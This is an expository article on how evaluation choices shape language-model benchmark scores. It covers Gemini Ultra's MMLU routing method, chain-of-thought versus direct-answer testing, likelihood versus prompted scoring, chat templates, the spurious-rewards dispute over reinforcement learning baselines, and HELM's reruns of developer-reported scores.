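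Pichai and Hassabis gave the public a different reason, writing that the new approach lets Gemini "think more carefully before answering difficult questions" instead of relying on its first impression. That describes only part of the method. Difficult questions are the most likely to split the vote, and when that happens the method discards the reasoning and uses the answer the model gives without it. Without this fallback, Gemini Ultra would have scored 85.0.

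Google also applied routing to GPT-4, with a separate threshold, and published the result, so Gemini's 2.7-point lead under routing comes from evaluating both models with the same method. But Google invented that method while working on Gemini, and its report presents it as the one under which Gemini Ultra scored highest. A team trying to maximize GPT-4's score might have chosen a different method.

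*Steering at the Frontier* (2023), published on December 12 by Microsoft, then OpenAI's main investor, reported an MMLU score of 90.10% for GPT-4, about eight more correct answers than Gemini Ultra's 90.04%. Microsoft used Medprompt, a prompting method it had developed for medical exam questions, which combines the answers from several calls to the model. GPT-4 scored 89.1% with five calls per question and 89.56% with 20. To gain the last half point, Microsoft added simpler prompts and a rule for choosing between the two sets of answers, and noted that Google had used a related method. The work took a couple of days. Outsiders could not repeat the final step immediately because it needed answer probabilities that GPT-4's public interface did not yet supply.

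By mid-December, published MMLU scores ranged from 84.2 to 90.1 for GPT-4 and from 83.7 to 90.0 for Gemini Ultra. Each range was wider than the 3.6-point gap between the two models in Google's announcement, though some of GPT-4's variation may come from differences between versions of the model.

Google's report mixes methods on other benchmarks too. On MMMU, a test with questions about images, it claims that Gemini Ultra leads GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, by more than 5 points. The scores are 62.4% and 56.8%, but Gemini's answers were chosen by majority vote from 32 replies, while GPT-4V's were single replies. With single replies, Gemini scored 59.4%, so its lead was 2.6 points.

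### A rerun with the same prompts

Gemini Ultra was not yet public, so outsiders could not check its score. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (Akter, Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead tested the smaller Gemini Pro, two OpenAI models and Mistral AI's open-weight Mixtral. All four models received the same two sets of prompts. One set was the usual 5-shot, answer-only prompts, and the other used chain-of-thought examples from Chain-of-Thought Hub and added "Let's think step by step". Each model gave one greedy reply per question, because Akter and colleagues judged that sampling many replies would be too expensive and impractical for many users.

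| Model | Answer-only | Chain of thought | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 80.48 | 78.95 | −1.53 |
| Mixtral | 68.81 | 59.57 | −9.24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.75 | 70.07 | +2.32 |
| Gemini Pro | 65.22 | 62.09 | −3.13 |

Mixtral beats GPT-3.5 Turbo by about a point with answer-only prompting, but it trails by more than 10 points with chain-of-thought prompting and drops from second place to last. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model that scores higher with chain-of-thought prompting.

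Akter and colleagues suggest that MMLU mostly tests knowledge, so reasoning has little to add. That could explain a gain close to zero, but it doesn't explain why Mixtral lost 9 points. Part of the drop may come from answer extraction. When the program could not find an answer in a chain of thought, it recorded "C", a rule taken from Chain-of-Thought Hub. Such a guess is right about a quarter of the time. If u is the share of replies that the program could not read, then:

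score = (1 − u) × accuracy on readable replies + u × 25

Extraction failures alone could explain Mixtral's drop from 68.81% to 59.57% if the program failed to read 21% of its chain-of-thought replies and Mixtral was as accurate on the rest as when it answered directly. The true share could be much lower, in which case the reasoning itself lowered accuracy. Akter and colleagues found extraction failures on BIG-Bench Hard, where some models reached the right answer but did not end with the exact sentence the program required. They loosened the rule for that benchmark's multiple-choice questions.

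The answer-only test had a stricter rule, under which the program took the first character of the reply as the answer. A badly formatted reply, such as one that began with a sentence, therefore got no credit, compared with about a quarter of a mark in the chain-of-thought test.

Google reported that Gemini Pro scored 71.8% with 5-shot prompting and 79.13% with uncertainty routing over eight chains, a gain of 7 points, whereas Akter and colleagues found a loss of 3. Routing can discard reasoning when the chains disagree, which is impossible in a test with only one chain. The prompts also differed, and Akter and colleagues attribute their lower overall scores to this. "Chain of thought" can therefore refer to procedures different enough to raise a model's score in one test and lower it in another.

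### Where written reasoning helps

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in total. Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking objects as they change hands), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

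Published results may favour tasks where a technique worked, so Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. They found the same pattern, with gains of up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, but little or no improvement on commonsense questions and reading comprehension. They adapted the answer extraction to each model and dataset to keep unreadable replies rare, so the doubt about Mixtral's score applies less to their results.

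Some MMLU questions require calculation and others don't. Sprague and colleagues divided them by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's reply, as a rough sign that the model had to calculate something. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from chain-of-thought prompting. On the rest, models did almost equally well with and without reasoning. A model's overall gain on MMLU therefore averages a large effect on a minority of questions with almost no effect on the others. This supports Akter and colleagues' view of the benchmark and makes a real 9-point loss for Mixtral look less likely.

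To find out why reasoning helps with calculation, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney counts 48 people, which overstates the true number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and the execution is calculating the answer, 40. Sprague and colleagues had models write their plans as short programs, then answer at once, work through the program step by step, or run it in a Python interpreter. In many cases, having a plan did not account for most of the improvement over a direct answer. Working through the steps brought a much larger gain, and running the program usually did best. The main benefit of a chain of thought therefore seems to come from execution rather than planning.

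*Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger survey, which used a language model to extract results from 1,737 papers. It again found that chain-of-thought prompting helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning. The advantage over direct answering was about the same with and without solved examples in the prompt. But the survey covers only four closed models, with more than two-thirds of its records from GPT-4, and leaves out models trained to reason.

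Chain-of-thought prompting lowers scores on some tasks. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) tested whether models could infer a pattern from input-output pairs and apply it to a new input. Models scored higher when they answered directly than when they were given chain-of-thought prompts. Reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering, used 40 times as many tokens and did no better than ordinary models answering directly.

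### Prompting models that already reason

Studies differ on whether telling a reasoning model to reason still helps. In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025), Ge, Liu and colleagues tested small and medium-sized open-weight models on six mathematics benchmarks and found that chain-of-thought prompts raised accuracy in 72% of cases. For example, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 42.3% on MATH when given only the problem and 75.6% with "Let's think step by step" added to the prompt.

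Most of that gain probably comes from getting the model to reason at all. Ge and colleagues found that the models often wrote fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning when given only the problem. The effect was also erratic. Adding the same phrase lowered an 8-billion-parameter version's score from 36.7% to 3.3% on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition.

The prompt seems to matter much less when the model reliably reasons without being told to. In *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, Salah and Muneer (2026) tested Grok-4.1 on 39 olympiad-level problems at four sampling temperatures. With its reasoning mode on, the model succeeded in 87 of 156 attempts with a plain prompt and 85 of 156 with a prompt to work step by step. Turning the mode on made a far larger difference, raising the number of successes across both prompts from 23 to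 172 out of 312 attempts.

Salah and Muneer conclude that the best prompt depends on the temperature, but the largest gap between the two prompts at any temperature was three problems, which could easily be chance. The scoring method had a bigger effect, as checking the answers by hand raised overall accuracy by 7 to 10 points over automatic extraction.

Solved examples are riskier than a simple instruction. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three models on GSM8K. They are not reasoning models of the DeepSeek-R1 kind, but one of them, Mathstral, was trained specifically for mathematics. The last column gives each model's best score with between one and 16 worked solutions from the benchmark's training set:

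| Model | Bare question | With "Let's think step by step" | With worked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

Mathstral did almost 10 points worse with worked solutions than with no help. Pushkin and colleagues argue that examples make a model imitate an unfamiliar style and format, which distracts it from the problem. Llama, the least specialised of the three in mathematics, sometimes gave an answer before working it out, and it gained from every kind of guidance. *From Medprompt to o1* reports that few-shot prompts also lowered the performance of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Without any special prompting, o1-preview largely beat GPT-4 with Medprompt.

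This weakens the case for Chain-of-Thought Hub's use of worked examples with every model, because the same examples can help one model and hinder another. Worked examples also affect answer extraction. After one worked example, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when a program searched for the dataset's answer marker, and 86.9% when Pushkin and colleagues prompted the model to state its final answer as a number.

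### When an answer-only test is not answer-only

In Pushkin and colleagues' test, the models could still reason when given only the question, and Mathstral wrote out its steps without being told to. Models also do this when a test explicitly asks for the answer alone. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 published comparisons between chain-of-thought prompting and direct answers. In 16 of them, nothing prevented the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer.

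Ariel and colleagues tested two ways of getting direct answers from 29 open-weight models. For requested answers, they told the model to give only the final answer, without any working. For forced answers, they also wrote the beginning of the answer into the model's reply and cut the model off after 16 tokens. On the 398 MATH-500 competition problems with numeric answers, 43% of requested answers ran past 16 tokens. An LLM judge found reasoning in 68% of a sample of these long answers, and in at most 1% of the short ones.

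The difference was large for the strongest model they tested, Qwen4-Max, a closed model run with its reasoning mode off. Chain-of-thought prompting raised its MATH-500 score by 2.7 points compared with requested answers and by 16.0 compared with forced ones. The length of its answers explains most of this. If long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones are as accurate as forced answers, then only the short ones leave room for improvement:

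gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − share of long answers) × gain over forced answers

Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the problems, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. The formula worked less well on GSM8K and failed on HotpotQA, where an answer can be long just because it is a long name.

Models differ in how much they reason unprompted, so the choice between requested and forced direct answers also affects comparisons between models. Ariel and colleagues compared every pair of models to see which gained more from chain-of-thought prompting. Switching from requested to forced answers reversed the result for about one pair in five. It also weakened the common conclusion that larger models gain more. On MATH-500, larger models gained more than smaller ones in seven of eight model series with requested answers, but in only four with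 forced answers.

Few-shot prompting with five solved examples that showed only the answers lowered average GSM8K accuracy by 5.67 points with requested answers but raised it by 2.87 points with forced ones. With requested answers, the examples led the models to stop writing out their reasoning, and the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. With forced answers, the models were already writing no reasoning, so the examples could only affect the answers themselves.

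Some older evaluation methods force a direct answer, though they aren't described that way. Likelihood scoring leaves no room for reasoning, and neither does Akter and colleagues' rule of reading only the first character. Sprague and colleagues instead asked models for a direct answer and checked that it came early in the reply.

### Choosing between the formats

The simplest argument for answer-only prompting is that it takes less computation. A model needs to write only one letter per MMLU question, while Google's method needed 32 chains per question, or about 450,000 for the full test. Answer-only prompting also separates what a model can recall from what it can work out, and it suits base models. These advantages hold only if the test prevents reasoning. According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off,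 so a tester has to ask for a direct answer or write the start of the model's reply. For such models, suites may compare several reasoning effort settings instead.

Chain-of-thought prompting is closer than answer-only prompting to how people use models. Sprague and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 already reasoned by default when given a suitable problem, and few users would want an assistant to do a long calculation without writing out the steps. But the score also depends on the number of chains, how they are combined, the program that extracts the answer, and the length limit. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports that, with a limit of 700 tokens on one dataset, a reasoning model scored 28.9 when it used its thinking stage and 51.3 when a prompt made it skip that stage. A tight limit can cut a model off before it has finished reasoning, so the test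 partly measures how briefly it reasons.

Ariel and colleagues recommend testing models the way they will be used, and estimated the effect of not doing so. They imagined a team that can use chain-of-thought prompting for only a third of its models and wants to pick those that will gain most. If the team will ask its other models for direct answers but picks models by their gains over forced answers, each chosen model gains 13 points less on MATH-500 than if the team had tested with requested answers. Forcing an answer can also change how a model behaves, so it doesn't purely measure how the model performs without reasoning.

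By that standard, none of the four methods in Google's report is a good guide for someone choosing between Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 as an everyday assistant. That person would normally read one reply, including any reasoning the model gives. Two of Google's methods allowed no reasoning, and the other two used 32 replies per question.

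## Ninety-five base and instruction-tuned models tested by two methods

In September 2026, researchers published a comparison of 95 open-weight models (45 base and 50 instruction-tuned) from 15 series, ranging from 0.1 to 104 billion parameters. They tested each model on multiple-choice questions from ten datasets, using one method that asks the model to choose an answer and another that doesn't ask it a question.

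In the first method, prompted answering, the model is given the question and its options, with an instruction to write only the letter of the correct option. It generates up to 15 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token, and a program searches the reply for a letter or the text of an option. A reply with more than one answer counts as wrong, so a model gets no credit for repeating the list of options.

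For the second method, statement likelihood, the researchers had a language model turn every option into a sentence. The question about bread dough in the LLaMA-65B case would become:

```
Salt makes bread dough rise.
Gas released by yeast makes bread dough rise.
Gluten makes bread dough rise.
Warm water makes bread dough rise.
```

The tested model processes each sentence separately, without the question or the other sentences. The program computes the sentence's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is per token, and takes the sentence with the lowest perplexity as the model's answer. Two LLM judges checked sentences from a sample of 900 items and rated 99% of them as keeping the meaning of the original question and answer.

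Statement-likelihood accuracy changed little between small and large models, and instruction tuning barely affected it. Prompted accuracy was lower in small models but rose steeply with size and overtook statement-likelihood accuracy. Tuning raised prompted accuracy further, so tuned models reached the crossover at a smaller size. Instruction tuning trains models to read a request, choose an answer and reply in the requested form, and the statement test uses none of these skills.

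Larger models tended to give the correct sentence a lower perplexity. But for most models, the gap between the best and second-best sentence stayed close to zero, probably because the four sentences share most of their words. A model that gets better at predicting English therefore assigns all of them a higher probability.

Tuned models' advantage in prompted answering may come partly from the prompts. Tuned models received a direct question, "Which is the correct answer?", while base models received an unfinished sentence to complete. The researchers also found in early trials that a single space at the end of the prompt could make several base models stop without answering, while tuned models still answered.

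### The control test

The contrast doesn't appear to come from reading probabilities instead of replies. In an early experiment with 51 of the models, the researchers gave base and tuned models the same prompt, with the question and all the options, and computed the perplexity of each option's text as a continuation. Scores from this method rose with model size about as steeply as prompted scores did, and the two slopes did not differ significantly (p = 0.58).

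Likelihood scoring therefore does not explain why the statement scores stay flat. The difference must come from posing a question, showing the options, or both, but the control adds both at once and cannot separate their effects. Cloze format, which gives the question without the options, would fall between the statement format and the control.

Across the 51 models, the two methods' scores had a correlation of only 0.54, so the methods are not interchangeable even though their slopes are similar. The January 2023 version of the EleutherAI harness, which was set up much like the control, gave LLaMA-65B a score 15 points lower than the one based on the model's answer letters.

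The choice of method also depends on what a suite is for. *INCLUDE-2.0*, a benchmark of more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages, uses prompted answering. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) explain that several commercial models do not supply probabilities and that likelihood scoring has its own biases from tokens and answer length. They concede that their scores may reflect the ability to follow instructions as well as regional knowledge, but argue that a model needs that ability to be useful in practice. This is a good defence for models that people will talk to, but a weaker one for base models, which developers usually intend to train further.

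### Are few-shot prompts fair to both kinds of model?

Chain-of-Thought Hub tested base and tuned models in one table and used solved examples to put them on an equal footing. The argument that Fu and colleagues give for this is short, and one of its premises is unstated:

1. A fair comparison needs a prompt that both kinds of model can handle. (This is the unstated premise.)
2. Zero-shot prompts suit instruction-tuned models better and may underestimate base models.
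3. Both kinds of model can learn a task from examples in the prompt.
4. Few-shot prompts are therefore the fairer choice.

The second premise is well supported. A base model has to guess from the prompt what kind of text comes next, and examples make this much clearer. Qian and colleagues compared test set-ups for small base models and found that five examples gave a more informative result than none in 70% of paired comparisons.

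The third premise is true but too weak to support the conclusion, which also requires that examples control the replies of base and instruction-tuned models equally well. Claude 3 is a counterexample. It could presumably detect the pattern in HELM's five examples, each of which ended in a single letter, but it still replied in full sentences because the examples did not override its tuning. A program that expected a bare letter would have given it a low score no matter how many questions it answered correctly.

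HELM's solution, an extra instruction for Claude 3, also means the models no longer all get the same prompt. This seems reasonable, but it means HELM judged fairness by whether each model had a proper chance to answer, so the tester has to decide how much help each model should get.

The objection applies less to the Hub than to an answer-only suite, because the Hub's examples contain written reasoning and a reply in sentences fits their format. A tuned model may still state its final answer in an unexpected form, though, and the Mathstral result in the previous section shows that worked examples can lower a model's score by almost 10 points compared with the bare question. The argument supports the narrower claim that few-shot prompts remove a known disadvantage for base models.

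The Hub's own measurements hardly test even that, because 14 of the 15 scores that Fu and colleagues measured themselves are for tuned models. The exception is LLaMA-65B's score on the Chinese exam questions.

### Chat templates

Instruction tuning usually trains a model on conversations in a fixed layout, with special tokens marking where the system prompt (the developer's general instructions), the user's message and the model's reply begin and end. A chat template puts new text into this layout. Without it, a tuned model receives raw text, as a base model would, and may not respond as if a user had asked it a question.

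Leaving out the template can raise the score. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that applying the template lowered accuracy on all six models tested, usually substantially, and therefore omits it. An earlier research team applied templates to three of the same models, so the two sets of results for those models are not directly comparable.

*LLM DNA* (2025) argues for omitting the template when a comparison includes both base and tuned models. Its reasoning is similar to that of Fu and colleagues, who also wanted both kinds of model to go through the same interface. The paper traces which models descend from which by comparing their responses, and omitting the template improved its accuracy by 1 to 3%. This makes sense for tracing ancestry, where the tester wants to see what a tuned model still has in common with its base. It makes less sense for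 benchmarking a chat assistant, since users always reach the assistant through its template.

Base models can react to a template in opposite ways. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) measured how often base models answered a question at all, with two templates and with none. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models did best with no template, answering every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate without one, which suggests, according to the paper, that it is close to a pure base model. A model that reliably answers questions without a template has probably seen many questions with answers during training, so two "base" models may have been prepared very differently for a test.

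A template can also add text that the tester did not write. If a tester supplies no system prompt, the template of the Qwen2.5-Math models inserts a default one, which tells the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a LaTeX box. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that another team's evaluation code had given the model this default prompt, although that team's paper listed no system prompt.

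### Six Norwegian models in nearly reverse order

The test format can also change how base models compare with each other. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian models, each with 2 billion parameters, under two set-ups. The model trained on the web collection MADLAD-400 came first when scored by accuracy in cloze format, and last when scored by the average probability of the right answer in multiple-choice format. The models trained on two collections of text machine-translated from English moved from the bottom to the top.

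Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It looks at every pair of models and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order and those that they put in opposite orders:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. Qian and colleagues report a tau of −0.6 for six models. Six models form 15 pairs, so the two set-ups ranked 12 pairs in the opposite order and 3 in the same order.

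In multiple-choice format, the probability of the right answer can depend heavily on how likely the model is to respond with a letter at all. Suppose one model gives each of the four letters a probability of 0.20 on every question, so it does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Another gives the right letter 0.05 and each wrong letter 0.01. The second model always ranks the right letter above the others, but it scores 0.05 while the first scores 0.20. Differences in familiarity with the format could therefore have contributed to the reversal.

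Nobody knows the true ranking of such models, so Qian and colleagues judged each set-up by three properties of its scores:

- The score should rise as a model trains on more text.
- The best model should finish well above chance, relative to the random variation in scores late in training.
- The ranking should stay much the same from one saved version of the models to the next, as measured by tau.

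They tested 26 models of 2 billion parameters in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish, then three multilingual models of 7 to 9 billion. To rate a single choice, such as the format, they compared set-ups that differed only in that choice and counted how often each option did better on the three properties:

| Option | Wins at 2 billion parameters | Wins at 7 to 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze format | 76% | 61% |
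| Multiple-choice format | 20% | 38% |
| Probability of the right answer | 93% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 6% | 37% |

Qian and colleagues recommend testing small models in cloze format and scoring them by the probability they assign to the right answer. As a small model assigns more probability to the right answer, its accuracy doesn't rise until that answer overtakes the others. For larger models, they consider multiple-choice format and accuracy reasonable alternatives, and they advise developers to reconsider both choices as their models grow. Using five solved examples and several differently worded prompts worked better at both sizes. They call the differences between sizes suggestive because they had only three larger models.

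The two set-ups that reversed the Norwegian ranking each follow only part of this advice. One uses the recommended cloze format with accuracy, the wrong measure for small models, and the other uses the recommended measure with the wrong format. Following the advice would give steadier scores, but Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a set-up could satisfy all three properties and still measure only a narrow ability.

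### A dispute over the starting score

In 2025, a dispute about reinforcement learning arose over how base models were tested. The method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, the program rewards the correct ones, and training makes similar solutions more likely. Researchers report how much the score rises from before training to after, so an unfairly low starting score makes the method look better.

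Shao and colleagues reported that training with rewards could substantially raise a model's score even when the rewards didn't depend on correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% before training. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Random rewards mostly failed to improve models from other developers.

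Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, and compared their starting scores with the model developer's figures or with a separate standardised evaluation. In most of the papers, they found, the starting scores were far too low. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper by Shao and colleagues, puts the disputed gap at about 15 points, 49.4% against 64.3%. Replacing the starting score changes the gains considerably:

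| What earned a reward | Score after training | Gain from 49.4 | Gain from 64.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| A particular wrong answer | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Chance | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Any answer in a box | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |

Chandak and colleagues argue that much of the improvement could come from better testing, without any training. They list suitable formats, better answer extraction, recommended sampling settings, a high enough length limit and few-shot prompts. If training mostly teaches a model to handle the test format, they say, it has not given the model new reasoning abilities.

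One reader objected that the last column combines two harnesses, taking the higher starting score from one and the scores after training from the other. The reader argued that a better harness might add 15 points to both, leaving the original gain unchanged. Chandak and colleagues agreed that it would be best to test every model on one harness, but replied that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained models. The reader had also pointed out that Qwen's report gave the model only 55.4% with four examples. That figure was for the full MATH benchmark, and two other papers had reported 63.6% and 64.8% on MATH-500. The reader ended up with a milder reading of the criticism, that the papers gave too little evidence for their conclusions.

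### What a prompt can do without training

Shao and colleagues then tested the untrained model with five prompts. They also recorded how many replies were in a form that the scoring program could read. The last column is a calculation from their figures, on the assumption that an unreadable reply earns nothing:

| Prompt | MATH-500 score | Readable replies | Accuracy on readable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
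| Qwen's default | 49.4 | 78.9% | 62.6% |
| The label "Math Problem:" | 55.8 | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo's prompt | 63.2 | 85.4% | 74.0% |
| Detailed format instructions | 61.6 | 93.1% | 66.2% |
| Latin placeholder text | 68.8 | 84.1% | 81.8% |

The best score came from placeholder text unrelated to mathematics. It beat the default by 19.4 points, almost as much as the gain from random rewards. Scores with the default and SimpleRL-Zoo's prompt differ by nearly 14 points, although both include the instruction to reason step by step and box the answer. The default puts this instruction in the system prompt, while SimpleRL-Zoo puts it after the question and uses the system prompt to describe the model as a helpful assistant.

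Readable replies explain only part of these differences, since detailed instructions produced the most readable replies but not the highest score. The prompt also affected how the model worked. With the default prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in about 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." raised the model's score by 15.0 points.

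In the same experiments, Shao and colleagues repeated the training with each prompt, and the runs that started at 49.4, 55.8 and 63.2 ended at similar scores. A better starting prompt therefore reduced the gain instead of raising the scores before and after training equally. This supports Chandak and colleagues on the size of the gain. However, each trained model was tested only with the prompt used in its training, so nobody compared a single trained model's scores under several prompts. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* still reports gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points.

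In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, another of the seven papers, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of their gain came from format. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0 to 72.8. When they repeated the training but rewarded any reply with a readable final answer, right or wrong, the score still reached 65.4. Rewarding format alone thus produced 29.4 of the 36.8 points gained.

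Wang and colleagues used an LLM judge to check whether the untrained model had been solving the problems without putting the answers in the required box. The judge looked for correct answers anywhere in the replies and gave the model 35.8%, almost the same as the ordinary scoring program, which ruled out that explanation. More likely, the model was failing to finish properly, since up to about 40% of its replies ended in repetition. Training on format seems to have taught it to reach an answer and stop.

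Chandak and colleagues had said that a trained model should at least beat few-shot prompting, which costs almost nothing. Wang and colleagues made that comparison too. They put the sail problem into the prompt, with a solution written by the model, and also tried the examples from Qwen's own evaluation code:

| Method | 1.5B model, MATH-500 | 7B model, MATH-500 | 7B model, average of six benchmarks |
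|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 36.0 | 51.0 | 22.4 |
| Qwen's first example | 34.6 | 54.0 | 20.6 |
| Qwen's four examples | 49.8 | 59.2 | 21.7 |
| The sail problem as an example | 59.0 | 75.4 | 37.4 |
| Training on the sail problem | 72.8 | 79.2 | 40.2 |

On MATH-500, one well-chosen example raised the 7B model's score by 24.4 points, and training raised it by 28.2. Training produced higher scores in every column of the table, but its advantage for this model was small. The table also adds to the doubts about the Hub's fairness argument, because even base models' few-shot scores depend on which examples the tester picks. Qwen's four examples raised the 7B model's MATH-500 score but slightly lowered its average over six benchmarks.

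### Practice for the test

A model may score well on a test because its training data included the test questions or many similar questions in the same format. Only the first is contamination in the usual sense, but both make comparisons between models harder to interpret.

The Qwen2.5-Math models may have had both advantages. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, cites a test in which models saw the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had to complete the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B reconstructed 3.8%. The gains from random rewards also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after Qwen2.5-Math-7B's release. The review lists two rival explanations for the random-reward result, a detail of the training algorithm and the strength of the model, and describes the question as unresolved.

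Training on questions that closely resemble a benchmark's test questions can raise a model's score even when the developer keeps the test questions themselves out of training. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination because the training and validation questions of MATH are so similar. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared reinforcement learning on benchmarks' public training questions with reinforcement learning on their test questions, and found nearly the same test scores. They conclude that such benchmarks can no longer distinguish further progress in training methods.

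A benchmark's public training questions share the test's subject, style and answer format, and developers are free to train models on them. If one base model was trained on these questions and another was not, a difference in their scores could reflect that training, a difference in general ability, or both. Giving both models the same prompt does not remove the advantage from training on the questions.

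## Developers' reported MMLU scores rerun on HELM

In May 2024, Mai and Liang tested 25 models on the full MMLU benchmark and compared the results with the developers' published scores. All eight closed models scored lower than their developers had reported, while 13 of the 17 open-weight models scored higher.

Mai and Liang had several reasons to distrust the published scores besides Google's uneven comparison of Gemini Ultra with GPT-4. Outside testers had obtained lower scores than developers for the same models. Many papers gave too little detail for anyone to recreate the prompts, and most developers did not report using an open-source harness. The PaLM 2 and GPT-4 papers gave scores for internal versions that outsiders could not use.

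For the rerun, Mai and Liang used 5-shot, answer-only prompts and scored the letter each model wrote. They used every test question and published all the prompts and replies. Only the Claude models received different prompts.

| Model | Access | Reported | HELM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Closed | 86.8 | 84.6 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | Closed | 86.4 | 82.4 | −4.0 |
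| PaLM 2 Unicorn | Closed | 81.2 | 78.6 | −2.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Closed | 79.0 | 75.9 | −3.1 |
| Claude 2.1 | Closed | 78.5 | 73.5 | −5.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Closed | 75.2 | 73.8 | −1.4 |
| Claude Instant | Closed | 73.4 | 68.8 | −4.6 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Closed | 71.8 | 70.0 | −1.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | Open | 79.5 | 79.3 | −0.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Open | 77.6 | 77.8 | +0.2 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | Open | 77.5 | 77.4 | −0.1 |
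| Yi 34B | Open | 76.3 | 76.2 | −0.1 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | Open | 73.4 | 74.4 | +1.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Open | 70.6 | 71.7 | +1.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | Open | 68.9 | 69.5 | +0.6 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | Open | 67.6 | 68.6 | +1.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Open | 66.6 | 66.8 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 7B | Open | 64.3 | 66.1 | +1.8 |
| Yi 6B | Open | 63.2 | 64.0 | +0.8 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | Open | 61.0 | 62.6 | +1.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | Open | 60.1 | 56.6 | −3.5 |
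| Phi 2 | Open | 56.7 | 58.4 | +1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | Open | 54.8 | 55.4 | +0.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | Open | 45.3 | 45.8 | +0.5 |
| OLMo 7B | Open | 28.3 | 29.5 | +1.2 |

Averaged across this table, the closed models scored 3.1 points lower on HELM than their developers reported, and the open models scored 0.5 points higher. On the full MMLU test, 3.1 points is about 430 correct answers.

The rerun also changed the ranking. Claude 2.1 fell from sixth of the 25 models by reported score to eleventh on HELM, behind four open models whose reported scores had been below or close to its own. Llama 3 70B overtook PaLM 2 Unicorn and trailed GPT-4 by 3.1 points instead of 6.9.

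All eight closed models fit the pattern, but they come from only three companies and five are Anthropic's, so the evidence is weaker than eight independent cases would be. The open-weight Mistral 7B is also an exception, since it lost 3.5 points, a larger drop than five of the closed models had.

HELM's figure is not necessarily correct either. Gemini Pro scored 70.0 on HELM, compared with the 71.8 Google reported and the 65.22 that Akter and colleagues obtained with the same kind of prompt. The two outside tests differ by 4.78 points, more than the 1.8 points between HELM and Google.

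### Closed, or just tuned?

The table can't establish that companies inflate their scores when nobody can check them, because the closed models probably differ from the open ones in training as well as in access.

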